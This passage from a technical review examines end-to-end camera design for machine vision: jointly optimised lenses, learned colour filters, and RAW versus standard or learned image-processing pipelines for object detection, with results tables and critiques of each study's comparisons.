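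It then convolves training photographs with the PSF, passes the blurred photographs to a classifier and compares the predictions with the correct labels. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, traces the error back through the classifier to the blurred pixels, then to the PSF, the landing points of the rays and finally the lens surfaces. Each surface changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats.

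In *The Differentiable Lens*, Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022) used a similar chain to design glass lenses for detecting cars, people and traffic signs, and included the type of glass in the search. Each glass had to come from a catalogue of 65. The optimiser adjusted refractive index and dispersion (how strongly a glass separates colours) as continuous values, while the simulated lens always used the catalogue glass nearest to them. The gradient was applied to the continuous values as if no substitution had happened. When the glass properties were allowed to vary freely instead, the search produced unrealistic glass and the detector did worse.

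### Searching with a moving network, a frozen one or a parts catalogue

Côté and colleagues optimise the lens and the detector jointly. The detection error was a noisy signal for optimising the lens, so they added penalties for large spot size, overlapping surfaces and rays that strike the glass at steep angles. Spot size is the classical measure of sharpness, and it still mattered in training even though the lens was not designed for picture quality. Without the spot-size penalty, the mAP of a four-element design fell from 32.2 to 11.1.

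Yang and colleagues wanted to drop that measure. They kept a trained classifier, ResNet-50, fixed and designed the lens from scratch, adding only a penalty on steep ray angles to prevent degenerate shapes. They also randomly distorted the training images, partly to stop the lens from converging to a perfect imaging lens. This suggests that a network trained on sharp photographs otherwise pushes the design towards sharpness. In the 2023 version, joint training then fine-tuned the lens. For each lens in the comparison, including the conventional ones, they fine-tuned a separate classifier on that lens's images for three epochs (passes through the training set).

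*TaCOS* (Yan and Dansereau, 2024) designs cameras from catalogue parts by combining a genetic algorithm with gradient descent, as *JOCA* does. In its main example, a camera for a mixed-reality headset has to detect objects, keep low thresholds in view so that the wearer doesn't trip, and supply features that software can match from frame to frame. The algorithm tries ten cameras per generation, and each captures 500 images in a virtual building. The best three survive, and the best five produce new cameras that mix their parents' settings, with random changes. Sensor width, height and pixel size vary freely before the algorithm substitutes the closest of 43 commercial sensors.

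After 20 generations, the jointly trained design reached a detection score of 0.64 in daylight, against 0.37 for the best of three simulated machine-vision cameras. At night it reached 0.57, against 0.36. Designs made with the detector frozen scored 0.46 in daylight and 0.37 at night, so the new hardware had almost no lead at night until the detector was trained on its images. The night design's sensor also had nearly five times the area of the largest sensor in the three existing cameras. The algorithm's score had no term for price or size, so the cameras being compared are not equal in cost.

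The same method chose the lens spacing and field of view of a stereo camera for a simulated car. Joint training gave a depth error of 0.14 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.19 when the network was frozen. Another method, based on reinforcement learning, reached 0.16 but took 67 minutes to converge instead of two. It did slightly better on a second measure that gives more weight to large distances.

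To check their simulator, Yan and Dansereau photographed a grey scale and found that the noise matched the noise in a simulated image of it. They also compared three physical cameras with their simulated versions on feature matching. The simulated cameras produced more correct matches than the physical ones, but their ranking was the same. A design search depends on getting that ranking right, although three cameras are a small test.

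### A sharp core and a wide halo

Yang and colleagues' lenses have a field of view of about 69° and an aperture of f/2.8. For each number of elements, the researchers designed one conventional lens by minimising spot size in their own software, and engineers with more than ten years' experience designed two others in the commercial program Zemax. The scores are classification accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

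| Lens elements | Task-driven lens | Three conventional lenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.08% | 65.63%, 68.54%, 67.01% |
| 3 | 73.40% | 70.04%, 69.92%, 68.52% |
| 4 | 73.61% | 72.27%, 68.88%, 68.56% |

Accuracy on the sharp original images was 75.63%. With three elements, blur lowers accuracy by 5.6 points for the best conventional lens and by 2.2 points for the task-driven lens. The task-driven lens has smaller leads with two and four elements, 1.5 and 1.3 points, while the conventional lenses differ from each other by 2.9 and 3.7 points. In those cases, accuracy depended more on who designed the conventional lens than on whether the designer aimed at spot size or at the task. Yang and colleagues also stress that a task-driven lens can replace a conventional one with an extra element. Two elements tie with three, with a margin of 0.04 points, and the margin for three against four is 1.1 points.

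The three-element task-driven lens has a slightly larger RMS spot size than its conventional counterpart, 10.41 against 9.32. Its PSF has a sharp central peak and a long, faint tail, which raises the RMS spot size. For example, a lens that sends 80% of its rays to within 1 micrometre of the centre and scatters the rest 20 micrometres away has an RMS spot size of about 9. A lens that sends every ray 8 micrometres away has a smaller RMS spot size, 8, even though none of its light reaches the centre. Scattered rays like those in the first example add haze to the picture, which lowers the PSNR, but the edges of objects stay in place.

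In the 2026 version, published in *Optics Express*, Yang and colleagues designed more three-element lenses for object detection, segmentation and matching pictures to captions. They then tested every lens on every task.

| Lens designed for | Classification (%) | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mAP) | Caption matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spot size | 70.04 | 35.45 | 36.08 | 54.4 |
| Classification | 73.40 | 40.80 | 41.44 | 68.2 |
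| Detection | 72.18 | 42.56 | 40.21 | 67.4 |
| Segmentation | 72.60 | 41.75 | 43.41 | 65.5 |
| Caption matching | 71.21 | 42.25 | 42.32 | 70.4 |

Each lens is best at its own task, but most of the gain isn't specific to the task. The segmentation lens improves segmentation by 7.3 points over the conventional lens, and the lens designed for classification improves it by 5.4. The gains from all four lenses apparently come from fine detail that survives the blur. The comparison uses only one conventional lens, and the paper is unclear about which one. Its text names one of the engineers' designs, but the accuracy given is that of the researchers' own design.

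The advantage also held with other classifiers. The three-element lens outperformed the best conventional one by 3.5 points with MobileNetV3, a small network for phones. The gap was 1.5 points with Swin-B and 1.8 with ViT-L, both much larger networks.

Restoration also closed half to two thirds of the gap. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of NAFNet, a network that removes blur, for each lens and classified the restored images. Accuracy improved for every lens, but the task-driven lenses still led the best conventional ones by 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points for two, three and four elements, and Yang and colleagues conclude that restoration cannot bridge the gap. By the data-processing inequality, restoration cannot have added information about the scene, so the part of the gap it closed must have come from the classifier's trouble with the conventional lenses' blur. The simulation in the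 2023 version supports this, since it convolves images with a PSF and adds no sensor noise, and without noise a blur destroys little information.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well their designs tolerate manufacturing and assembly errors. They gave each lens three random sets of errors and kept the classifier trained for the perfect version. With three elements, the task-driven lens lost 0.56 points on average and the conventional lens lost 3.77. With four elements, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.17. Three sets of errors are too few to show how badly the worst lens in a production run would perform. *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025) accounts for such errors during training by randomly perturbing the lens and penalising designs whose PSF changes a lot as a result.

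Joint training from flat surfaces failed to converge. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many local minima in lens design and poor gradients from an undertrained network. When it started from the best conventional lens, joint training reached 69.55%, 71.94% and 73.44% with two, three and four elements. The four-element result was only 0.17 points below that of the task-driven lens.

Yang and colleagues checked the simulator against a Canon EOS R6 camera with a 50 mm lens, wide open at f/1.8. The measured sharpness closely followed the simulated curves, and the PSFs, measured with a tiny bright square on a tablet, had the predicted shapes at three positions in the frame. This supports the ray tracing for that commercial lens, but it doesn't test the new designs, and they do not report building any of them.

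### Learned colour filters

Colour filters give a designer a different kind of freedom, since the proof about blur does not cover the choice of colours. In *Beyond Bayer*, Khan and Gauch simulated a camera for segmenting street scenes and made its filters trainable. Each filter passes a mixture of red, green and blue, and the segmentation error adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. A trainable demosaicing step turns the mosaic back into an image, which SegFormer-B4, a transformer network, then labels pixel by pixel. On KITTI-360, a dataset of urban scenes in normal conditions, they obtained these scores:

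| Simulated camera | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No sensor simulation, clean colour image | 0.6396 |
| Fixed Bayer filters, sharp PSF | 0.6043 |
| Learned 2×2 filters, sharp PSF | 0.6229 |
| Learned 3×3 filters, sharp PSF | 0.6165 |
| Learned 4×4 filters, sharp PSF | 0.6133 |
| Learned 2×2 filters, learned PSF | 0.6031 |

Learning the filters recovers about half of the mIoU lost to the simulated sensor, yet the filters hardly changed. They converged to nearly pure red, green, green and blue, and a score for how much the filters in a tile differ was 0.831, against 0.833 for Bayer's own pattern. Khan and Gauch attribute the gain to the exact mixtures together with the joint training of demosaicing and network through the sensor. But joint training is also possible with Bayer filters. If their fixed camera was already trained that way, a tiny change in the filters raised mIoU by 0.019. Confirming such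 an effect would take repeated runs, and they report one score per configuration. If it was not, much of the gain may come from the training rather than the filters. Testing a camera with exact Bayer filters and otherwise identical training would show how much the filters contribute.

Larger tiles did worse because extra filters add no new colour information when the source images have only three channels. Each filter in a 4×4 tile also recurs only every four pixels along a row, which samples the scene more coarsely. The larger tiles' unusual filters, such as an almost equal mixture of red and green, did not make up for this.

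Khan and Gauch present the drop from 0.6229 to 0.6031 with a learned PSF as what their theory predicts, but the theory implies only that a learned PSF cannot beat a sharp one. Keeping the PSF sharp would have avoided the drop, so either training failed to find the best available PSF or the simulated lens could not form a perfectly sharp image. The failed joint training in the lens study makes the first explanation plausible.

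Khan and Gauch ran the same experiment on ACDC, a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow, but not all the cameras used the same simulation of the sensor. The fixed camera and the camera with a learned PSF used an earlier version, while the cameras with learned filters and a sharp PSF used a corrected one. They therefore treat the comparison of PSFs on ACDC as indicative only. The filters' gain there, from 0.6654 to 0.6853, calls for the same caution because it also compares cameras across the two versions. The two cameras that used the earlier version can be compared directly. The one with learned optics, filters and noise settings scored 0.6906, against 0.6654 for the fixed one. The same comparison on KITTI-360 showed no gain.

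The researchers have changed their view of optics. In December 2025, their *Learning to Sense for Driving* credited optics and colour filters with the largest gains in segmentation on the same dataset, but the evidence was thin. The paper claims an improvement of up to 6.8 points over fixed pipelines but has no table of those pipelines' scores, and it shows the effect of each component only in example pictures. It gives the network's size as 0.47 million parameters in one place and about a million in another, and its speed as both 28 and more than 150 frames per second. The later experiment deserves more weight because it is better controlled, at least on KITTI-360.

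### How the lens studies fit with the proofs

A learned point spread function hurt segmentation in one simulation, but in the other, the lenses of Yang and colleagues raised segmentation from 36.08 to 43.41 mAP. The distinction Khan and Gauch draw between single labels and pixel-by-pixel maps therefore cannot fully explain the results.

More importantly, the two studies use different baselines. Khan and Gauch compare a learned PSF with a perfectly sharp one, which leaves no room for improvement, while Yang and colleagues compare it with the blur of a cheap lens. None of the lenses from Yang and colleagues reached the accuracy of the sharp originals, so their results are consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

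Côté and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this reading because they varied lens quality. They simulated lenses with two, three and four spherical elements for BDD100K, a driving-image dataset, and measured mean average precision (mAP) with three kinds of training.

| Lens elements | Detector trained on sharp images | Detector retrained for the lens | Lens and detector trained jointly |
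|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 30.3 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 33.6 |

Without lens blur, the detector scored 34.1. Joint design added 1.7 points to the worst lens but only 0.3 and 0.2 to the better ones, which were already close to that limit. Retraining the detector added far more. With the two-element lens, it accounted for 15.7 of the 17.4 points gained between the first column and the last. If a study compared a jointly trained system with an ordinary camera and an unadapted detector, the lens would appear to produce a gain that came almost entirely from retraining the detector.

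The trend is somewhat irregular. When Côté and colleagues simulated twice the resolution, so that the blur covered more pixels, joint design gained 3.1, 0.2 and 0.9 points. On a second driving dataset at that resolution, joint design of the three-element lens lost 0.1 points.

The two-element lens's detection score improved even though its average spot size grew from 80 to 136 micrometres. With so few surfaces, the lens cannot be sharp everywhere, so the search gave up sharpness in the corners to improve the centre, where most of the objects are. Average spot size doesn't reflect this benefit because it gives every part of the image equal weight, whether that part shows empty sky or the road ahead.

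RMS spot size is also a poor guide to how much information a lens delivers. In the earlier example, an ideal lens collected 2 bits from stripes with 15 times the power of the noise. A lens whose spot has a sharp core and a halo would collect 1.7 bits if it passed the stripes at 80% of their contrast. A lens with an even spot of slightly smaller RMS size would collect 0.1 bits if it passed them at 10%. In a camera with noise, the lens with the larger RMS spot size could therefore deliver more information to any network, though still less than the ideal lens.

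### Manufactured lenses and extra light

Some task-driven lenses have been built as well as simulated. Tseng, Mosleh and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Compound Optics and Processing Pipeline Optimization for End-to-end Camera Design*, optimised a three-element lens together with the settings of a commercial ISP and an object detector. The lens-design software Zemax traces rays accurately but doesn't supply gradients, so the team used it to simulate 55,000 variations of the lens, then trained a network to predict the PSF and the loss of brightness towards the edges from the lens parameters. This network supplied the gradients. Updating everything at once worked badly in their tests, so they adjusted the lens, ISP and detector in turn, penalising large changes, and then fine-tuned them together.

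They manufactured three optimised lenses, one each for picture quality, object detection and traffic lights. They also manufactured two iterations of a conventional design, the final version of which had taken an experienced engineer a month. On a test vehicle, an optimised and a conventional camera filmed side by side with the same exposure time, each with a detector fine-tuned to its measured PSF. Across 2,005 pairs of images, mAP for pedestrians and vehicles was 46 with the optimised lens and 40 with the conventional one. For traffic light state, mAP across 2,264 pairs was 31 with the optimised lens and 27 with the conventional one.

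The optimised lenses had wider apertures, about f/3.2 compared with f/4.4 for the conventional lenses. The light a lens collects scales with the inverse square of this number, so they gathered up to 1.9 times as much in the same exposure. Tseng and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to dark parts of the scene, where the ISP amplified noise in the conventional camera's images. The search found a useful trade, a little more blur for much more light, but an engineer told to favour light over sharpness might have found it too. The experiment didn't include a conventional f/3.2 lens, so it is unclear how much the shape of the PSF added. The proofs don't apply to this gain because they compare lenses that receive the same amount of light.

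The same two tasks improved by 9 and 8 points in simulation, but by 6 and 4 in the road tests. The test images were different, so the gap doesn't measure simulation error alone. Côté and colleagues found a more direct sign of such error when they applied the substitute-network method to their own four-element lens. The resulting design scored 30.8 mAP when simulated with the substitute network and 29.0 with exact ray tracing. At twice the resolution, the scores were 23.9 and 18.4. An optimiser searches for designs with high scores, and some designs score highly only because the simulator models them inaccurately.

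### What the source photographs leave out

Nearly all these lens and filter simulations start from photographs that another camera has already focused, demosaiced, denoised and compressed, so a simulated lens can only add to that camera's losses. Côté and colleagues point out that the photographs must be visibly sharper than the images the modelled lens would produce, so they model only simple lenses with strong blur. The method is therefore of little use for testing whether a good lens could be improved.

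The problem is worse for colour filters, because a simulated filter array partly resamples values that another camera's demosaicing estimated. Tseng and colleagues interpolate 50 colour bands from the photographs' three channels, which puts the data in the format their sensor model needs but adds no new information about the materials in the scene.

Brightness is a similar problem. Côté and colleagues treat pixel values as proportional to light, although finished photographs have normally been gamma-corrected. Photographs also clip bright objects. A headlamp may be thousands of times brighter than the road and still have a pixel value of 255, so the simulated blur around it is much too faint. The error matters most for a PSF with a long tail, which at night would spread the headlamp's real light over any dark pedestrian nearby.

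Reflections inside the lens add to the haze, but ray tracers commonly ignore them. *Automated design of compound lenses with discrete-continuous optimization* (2025) explicitly assumes that each ray passes through every surface once and in order, which excludes reflections between surfaces and glare. Simulations also simplify focus. Côté and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues place the whole scene at infinity, and Yan and Dansereau assume that everything is far enough away to be sharp. A plastic lens changes shape and refractive index as it warms up, which shifts the focus, but none of these three studies tests a design under that shift.

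The best design can depend on how much noise the simulation assumes. Yan and Dansereau (2026) studied cameras that have a patterned mask in the aperture and estimate both depth and a sharp image. When they raised the simulated noise to 100 times its normal level, the search selected an aperture of about 1.0 mm and the largest pixels available. At 200 times the normal level, it kept the same sensor but widened the aperture to about 1.3 mm to admit more light. The optimisation penalised shorter focal lengths, so these values depend on that penalty as well as on the noise.

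## Comparing RAW, standard and task-tuned processing

A designer can give the model the RAW image, run the image through a standard ISP first, or tune or replace the ISP so that its output suits the model. By the data-processing inequality, a standard ISP cannot add information about the scene, so an ideal model would do at least as well on RAW images. Real detectors often do worse on RAW images, though, mostly because of how people train them.

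### Removing the stages one at a time

In *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) studied how much of the ISP is needed for computer vision. To avoid collecting and labelling new RAW images, they wrote a program that converts ordinary photographs into approximate RAW images by reversing the ISP's steps. It undoes the gamma curve and colour conversions, adds noise back and deletes two of the three colour values at each pixel. The program can then process the result with any selection of ISP stages. On a photograph of a colour chart, the approximate values differed from the camera's own RAW values by about 1% on average.

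Buckler and colleagues tested eight algorithms. Five were neural networks: three classifiers for 32 × 32 pixel images, an object detector and a face identifier. The other three were hand-written programs for optical flow (how each part of a picture moves between frames), stereo depth and 3D scene reconstruction from many photographs. They retrained the networks for each version of the ISP but did not change the hand-written programs.

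One set of experiments switched off a single stage at a time, and another switched off all but one. Colour conversion and gamut mapping, which fits colours into the range a display can show, hardly mattered. Without gamut mapping, the deepest classifier's error rose from 6.3% to 6.6%. Gamma correction and demosaicing mattered a lot. The reconstruction program found too few features to match and failed without gamma correction. The optical-flow error nearly doubled without demosaicing, from 0.227 to 0.448. Only stereo matching was sensitive to noise, with an error of 0.425 on noisy images and 0.245 on clean ones.

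With only demosaicing and gamma correction, the deepest classifier's error was 7.2%, the largest loss outside stereo. Stereo also needed denoising, which reduced its error from 0.33 to 0.25. Some of the smaller differences mean little because error also varies between training runs. The face identifier's error fell from 8.65% to 7.9% without gamut mapping, but it ranged from 8.22% to 10.35% across ten training runs on unaltered images. Many later comparisons give only one score per method, and the scores differ by a point or less.

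To save energy, Buckler and colleagues proposed a sensor with a low-power mode that replaces the two important stages, demosaicing and gamma compression. It merges each 2×2 Bayer block into one colour pixel and drops one of the green readings, so the image needs no demosaicing but has lower resolution. It also digitises brightness in 5-bit logarithmic steps instead of 12-bit even ones, so it needs no separate gamma step. The sensor and ISP use about the same power, and analogue-to-digital conversion accounts for about half of the sensor's share. In their model the 5-bit converter uses 99.95% less energy than the 12-bit one, so the sensor's consumption falls by about half. Switching off the ISP as well brings the saving to about 75% of the total. They did not build this sensor, and their energy estimate leaves out the extra circuitry and the energy needed to send data off the chip.

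The experiment also could not test whether a model benefits from the precision an ISP discards, because the source photographs had only 8 bits per colour and the program could not restore the finer steps of a real RAW image. It could still show that an ISP stage was unnecessary.

Later work on real RAW images supports the finding about gamma. In *RAWDet-7*, Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on RAW images reduced to 4, 6 or 8 bits. Four bits give only 16 levels. With even steps and rounding down, the dark sleeve from the street example, at 0.02 of full scale, lands on level 0 and the wall behind it, at 0.08, on level 1. With a gamma curve of 1/2.2 applied before rounding, they land on levels 2 and 4. Fatima and colleagues found that 4-bit RAW images with a suitable curve can match 8-bit sRGB images when both detectors train on the same amount of data.

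### Tuning an ISP through the detector

The most direct way to tune an existing ISP is to treat it as a black box. An optimiser picks values for settings such as contrast and denoising strength, the ISP processes a set of labelled images, and the detector's accuracy on them guides the next choice. This works even on a finished chip whose inner workings are secret. *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by Mosleh and colleagues that runs the actual hardware during tuning. However, every trial requires processing and scoring many images. Another approach is to train a network to imitate the ISP and then use that network's gradients, as Tseng and colleagues later did for a lens. Other searches also choose which stages to include and in what order, and often take several hours. The result is normally one ISP for all scenes.

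Designers can also write every stage as a differentiable formula and train the ISP together with the detector. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dark-ISP*, did this for photographs taken in the dark. Their ISP begins with a linear step:

$$I' = C\,B\,W\,I = P\,I$$

Here *I* holds the four readings of a Bayer block, *W* multiplies them by white-balance gains, *B* averages the two greens and *C* converts the colours. *P*, the product of *C*, *B* and *W*, is a table of 12 numbers. Small networks add corrections to *P*, some for the whole image and some for individual pixels.

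The second step is a tone curve:

$$F(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{8} c_k\, f_k(x)$$

The first term is a constant, and each of the others is a polynomial that leaves black and white unchanged and brightens the shadows. A network predicts the weights *c*ₖ separately for every pixel, so the ISP can brighten a dark doorway without washing out the lamp beside it. An extra training term pulls the linear step towards the matrix that would best reproduce the final image.

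Guo and colleagues tested the parts of their design on LOD, a dataset of 2,230 low-light photographs. The linear step alone gave an mAP of 66.6, the tone curve alone 67.1, both together 68.7, and both with the extra training term 70.4. Replacing the polynomials with a single learned gamma value, with the rest of the design unchanged, gave 68.0.

*RAW-Adapter* also learns its gain, white balance, colour matrix and denoising through the detector. It passes features from the intermediate images directly to the detector's inner layers, so the detector does not depend entirely on the final image.

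### Choosing the steps for each picture

AdaptiveISP picks a different sequence of processing steps for each image. It starts from a linear, demosaiced image and chooses from ten modules, including exposure, gamma, tone mapping, white balance, denoising, and one that either sharpens or blurs. The detector, a pretrained YOLOv3 network, stays frozen.

Each round of training begins with a small "policy" network. Its input is the current image, a record of the modules already used and the number of the step. It outputs a probability for every module, along with settings for that module. The program applies one module, runs YOLOv3 on the image from before and after, and compares both sets of boxes with the correct ones. The reward for the step is

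$$r_i = D(s_i) - D(s_{i+1}) - P_i$$

where *D* is the detection error, *s*ᵢ the image before the step and *s*ᵢ₊₁ the image after it. The penalty *P*ᵢ discourages using a module twice, settling on favourites too early, and choosing slow modules. A second network estimates how much reward is still to come from a given image, so a step can earn credit for improvements that it makes possible later. The new image then goes back to the policy network for the next step, up to a total of five.

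The time penalty favors faster processing steps. Suppose sharpening would lower the detection error by 0.05 and white balance by 0.03 (invented numbers). Without the penalty, sharpening is the better choice. But sharpening takes 6.3 milliseconds and white balance takes 1.7. At a penalty of 0.01 per millisecond, the net reward is −0.013 for sharpening and +0.013 for white balance, so the policy learns to choose white balance.

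After training, the system no longer needs the labels or the detector to choose its steps. The policy network takes about 1.2 milliseconds per step on a modest graphics card. On LOD, with a box counting as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, Wang, Xu and colleagues obtained these scores with YOLOv3:

| Processing | Steps | mAP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ISP | – | 55.6 |
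| Fixed steps, settings tuned for detection | 10 | 70.1 |
| AdaptiveISP | 1 | 69.6 |
| AdaptiveISP | 2 | 70.9 |
| AdaptiveISP | 3 | 71.3 |
| AdaptiveISP | 5 | 71.4 |

The full version's modules take an average of 14.7 milliseconds per image. A time penalty of 0.01 reduces this to 11.5 milliseconds and lowers the mAP to 71.0. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the time to 9.2 milliseconds and the mAP to 69.9. These times are sums of the module times, so they exclude the policy network, which would add about 6 milliseconds for five decisions.

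AdaptiveISP gains 15.8 points over the existing ISP, but choosing steps for each picture accounts for little of this. A fixed sequence with tuned settings gains 14.5 points, and a single well-chosen step gains 14. When Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted images into three groups by the sequence AdaptiveISP had chosen, then swapped the sequences between groups, the mAP at 50% overlap changed by a point or less. Most of the benefit apparently comes from making dark pictures look more like those the frozen detector was trained on. Two other detectors, not used in training AdaptiveISP, also improved, by 12.7 and 23.7 points. Retraining a detector on the existing ISP's pictures might have had a similar effect, but the main comparison doesn't include such a detector.

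AdaptiveISP never selected denoising, even for these noisy low-light images, which agrees with Buckler and colleagues' findings. Guo and colleagues also found little use for it. On LOD, a network that denoised the images before detection scored 64.7, while a default ISP scored 67.3. The results on colour seem to conflict, because AdaptiveISP applied a colour correction matrix to nearly every image and reduced the saturation of all of them, while Buckler and colleagues found colour processing almost irrelevant. The most likely reason is that Buckler and colleagues retrained their networks, which could then adapt to odd colours, whereas AdaptiveISP used a frozen detector.

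### RAW and sRGB scores from 2025 and 2026

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SimROD*, compared RAW and standard images using the same small detector and the same simple enhancement, a learned gamma curve for each colour channel. Their full method for RAW images adds a small network that sharpens local detail using the green readings, which are less noisy than the red or blue ones. They used LOD and also PASCAL RAW, which has 4,259 photographs of people, cars and bicycles in normal light. The stricter mAP in this table averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

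| Input | LOD, mAP | LOD, 50% overlap | PASCAL RAW, mAP | PASCAL RAW, 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sRGB, learned gamma | 25.6 | 44.6 | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| RAW, learned gamma | 25.5 | 46.2 | 68.4 | 94.3 |
| RAW, full method | 26.7 | 46.3 | 69.7 | 95.1 |

With equal enhancement, RAW and sRGB have the same mAP on LOD, and sRGB scores 1.9 points higher on PASCAL RAW. The full RAW method, which adds another network, scores higher than sRGB on LOD but 0.6 points lower on PASCAL RAW. It scores higher on both datasets when a detection needs only 50% overlap with the labeled object to count. Its advantage over sRGB is hard to interpret because the sRGB images did not get the extra network. Xie and colleagues expected sRGB to do well here because their detector was pretrained on sRGB images.

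*Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (Ye, Zhang and Han, 2025) covers more cameras. Its own method splits a RAW image into bands of coarse and fine detail and learns a separate gamma curve for each band. The first three datasets in this table consist of dark scenes, and the two phone datasets consist of bright scenes with many small objects.

| Dataset | sRGB, mAP | Plain RAW, mAP | Enhanced RAW, mAP |
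|---|---|---|---|
| LOD | 35.9 | 34.0 | 39.7 |
| NOD, Nikon camera | 25.9 | 14.3 | 29.7 |
| NOD, Sony camera | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Huawei phone | 17.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| iPhone | 29.1 | 28.8 | 30.7 |

Plain RAW trails sRGB on four of the five, and on the Nikon images its score nearly halves. Guo and colleagues found the reverse in their tests on NOD. Nikon images that had only been demosaiced scored 27.6 against 27.4 for a default ISP, while those from the Sony scored 19.7 against 28.3. The two teams used different detectors and training settings. Since images from the same camera did well in one team's tests and badly in the other's, the low scores probably come from unstable training and not from anything missing in the images.

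The enhanced RAW images did better than sRGB on all five datasets, by 1 to 3.8 points. As in *SimROD*, the sRGB images got no comparable enhancement.

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of bit depth from that of learned processing, which other studies tend to mix. They gave the detector two versions of images from a default ISP, one with low bit depth and one processed from the full Bayer data. On LOD, with a mid-sized network, these scored 59.1 and 67.3. Their own learned ISP, also using the full data, scored 70.4. The extra precision therefore added 8.2 points and the learned processing added 3.1. Comparing only 59.1 with 70.4 would attribute the whole 11.3-point gain to the learned ISP. On a synthetic dataset they derived from ordinary photographs, the two versions of the default ISP scored 21.4 and 21.5, which makes sense because running an ISP backwards cannot recover precision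 that the photographs never had.

The effect of processing also depends on the detector. In the *RAW-Adapter* experiments on LOD, plain RAW and the default ISP scored almost the same with RetinaNet (58.5 and 58.4), but plain RAW did better with Sparse R-CNN (57.7 against 53.9). *RAW-Adapter* scored 62.1 with RetinaNet and 59.2 with Sparse R-CNN. In normal light, there was little room for improvement. On PASCAL RAW with a small RetinaNet, plain RAW scored 87.7, *RAW-Adapter* 88.7, and RAW with only a logarithmic curve 88.9.

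The *RAW-Adapter* benchmark adds 17 kinds of degradation to RAW images, such as darkness, fog, blur and sensor faults. When the detectors had trained on the same kind of degradation, the learned ISP helped most in the dark, by 4 points with the larger RetinaNet. When they had trained only on normal images, it sometimes lowered scores. On overexposed images, plain RAW scored 80.5 and *RAW-Adapter* 63.3. Randomly changing brightness, colour, blur and noise during training raised *RAW-Adapter*'s score to 78.9.

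Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ILLRAW*, drop the idea of an ISP altogether. They replace the detector's first layer with one made for Bayer data. It estimates a map of bright and dark regions, extracts one set of features guided by the green readings and another guided by red and blue, and uses the map to decide how to combine them. The thinking behind this is that green readings keep more detail in the dark, while red and blue take longer to saturate in bright areas. On AODRaw, 7,785 RAW images taken in daylight, darkness, rain and fog, they report these results:

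| Input | Cascade R-CNN, mAP | Deformable DETR, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| sRGB | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| RAW | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| ILLRAW | 23.3 | 22.3 |

Wang, Liang and colleagues conclude that the value of RAW depends on the detector. The table is weak evidence for that, because in each column they trained one of the two baselines themselves and took the other from an earlier study. They took the RAW score for Cascade R-CNN and the sRGB score for Deformable DETR. The earlier study had also applied a gamma curve to its RAW images. When Wang, Liang and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on RAW images without a gamma curve, it scored 16.8.

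ILLRAW's lead is large enough to hold despite these doubts, at least with Cascade R-CNN. Part of it comes from pretraining on synthetic RAW images, since the same design with ordinary pretrained weights scored 22.4. The new layer slows the detector only slightly, from 40.8 to 38.1 images per second. ILLRAW's advantage over sRGB is smaller on the older datasets, with scores of 62.3 against 59.4 on LOD and 88.7 against 88.3 on PASCAL RAW.

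These LOD scores cannot be compared across studies, because scores for plain sRGB alone range from 25.6 to 59.4, depending on the detector, the training and the overlap a box needs to count as correct.

### Why more information can give a lower score

Pretraining is one reason. Detectors usually start with weights from ImageNet or COCO, both large collections of sRGB photographs, and then adapt to the new data. Xie and colleagues found that, on demosaiced RAW images, COCO weights raised their detector's score at 50% overlap from 27.7 to 46.0 on LOD and from 85.0 to 93.0 on PASCAL RAW. No enhancement in their study made nearly as much difference on these two datasets. Any comparison that gives both formats the same sRGB weights therefore favours sRGB.

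No RAW collection of that size exists for pretraining, but researchers can convert sRGB photographs into synthetic RAW. For ILLRAW, pretraining on synthetic RAW gave 23.3 mAP, only slightly more than the 23.0 from the same pretraining on sRGB. Starting from random weights still gave 21.7, so the penalty for missing pretraining varies a lot. One difference is that COCO weights initialize an entire detector, while ImageNet weights initialize only the feature extractor.

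Linear data are also awkwardly distributed, with most pixels in a RAW image near black and a few far brighter. The effect is clearest on ROD, a dataset of day and night driving scenes with 24-bit values. Without any tone curve, the detector of Xie and colleagues scored 4.8 mAP. A standard gamma curve raised this to 7.6, and four learned exponents, one per Bayer channel, raised it to 30.9. Gamma curves add no information, so the detector had the same information in all three cases.

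The learned exponents had to lie between 1/10.5 and 1/7, which gives a much steeper curve than the 1/2.2 used for ordinary photographs. If a dark object is at one ten-thousandth of full scale and its background is four times as bright, their linear values differ by less than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A gamma of 1/2.2 separates them by about 3 levels, and a gamma of 1/8 by about 15. Ye and colleagues think that such closely spaced values make the training gradients vanish, which would fit the erratic results on the NOD cameras.

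A network could learn such a curve from enough examples, but RAW datasets are small. LOD has 1,800 training images and PASCAL RAW has 2,129, whereas ImageNet has more than a million. Fatima and colleagues merged four RAW datasets into one with about 25,000 training images from five sensors, and detectors trained on the whole set did better than those trained on its parts.

Fatima and colleagues also found many mistakes in the old labels. In one PASCAL RAW picture the annotators had marked a single car and ignored the others, and elsewhere a motorcycle was labelled as a person. They replaced the labels using a large detection model and human checks, but worked from the sRGB versions of the pictures. An object visible only in the RAW data therefore probably has no label, and a detector that finds it loses points for a false alarm.

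### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would derive every input from the same set of exposures. It would also vary precision and processing separately. Guo and colleagues did this by comparing 8-bit and full-precision images, each processed with a standard ISP and with only demosaicing and a learned tone curve. Otherwise, a gain from additional bits could be mistaken for a gain from skipping the ISP.

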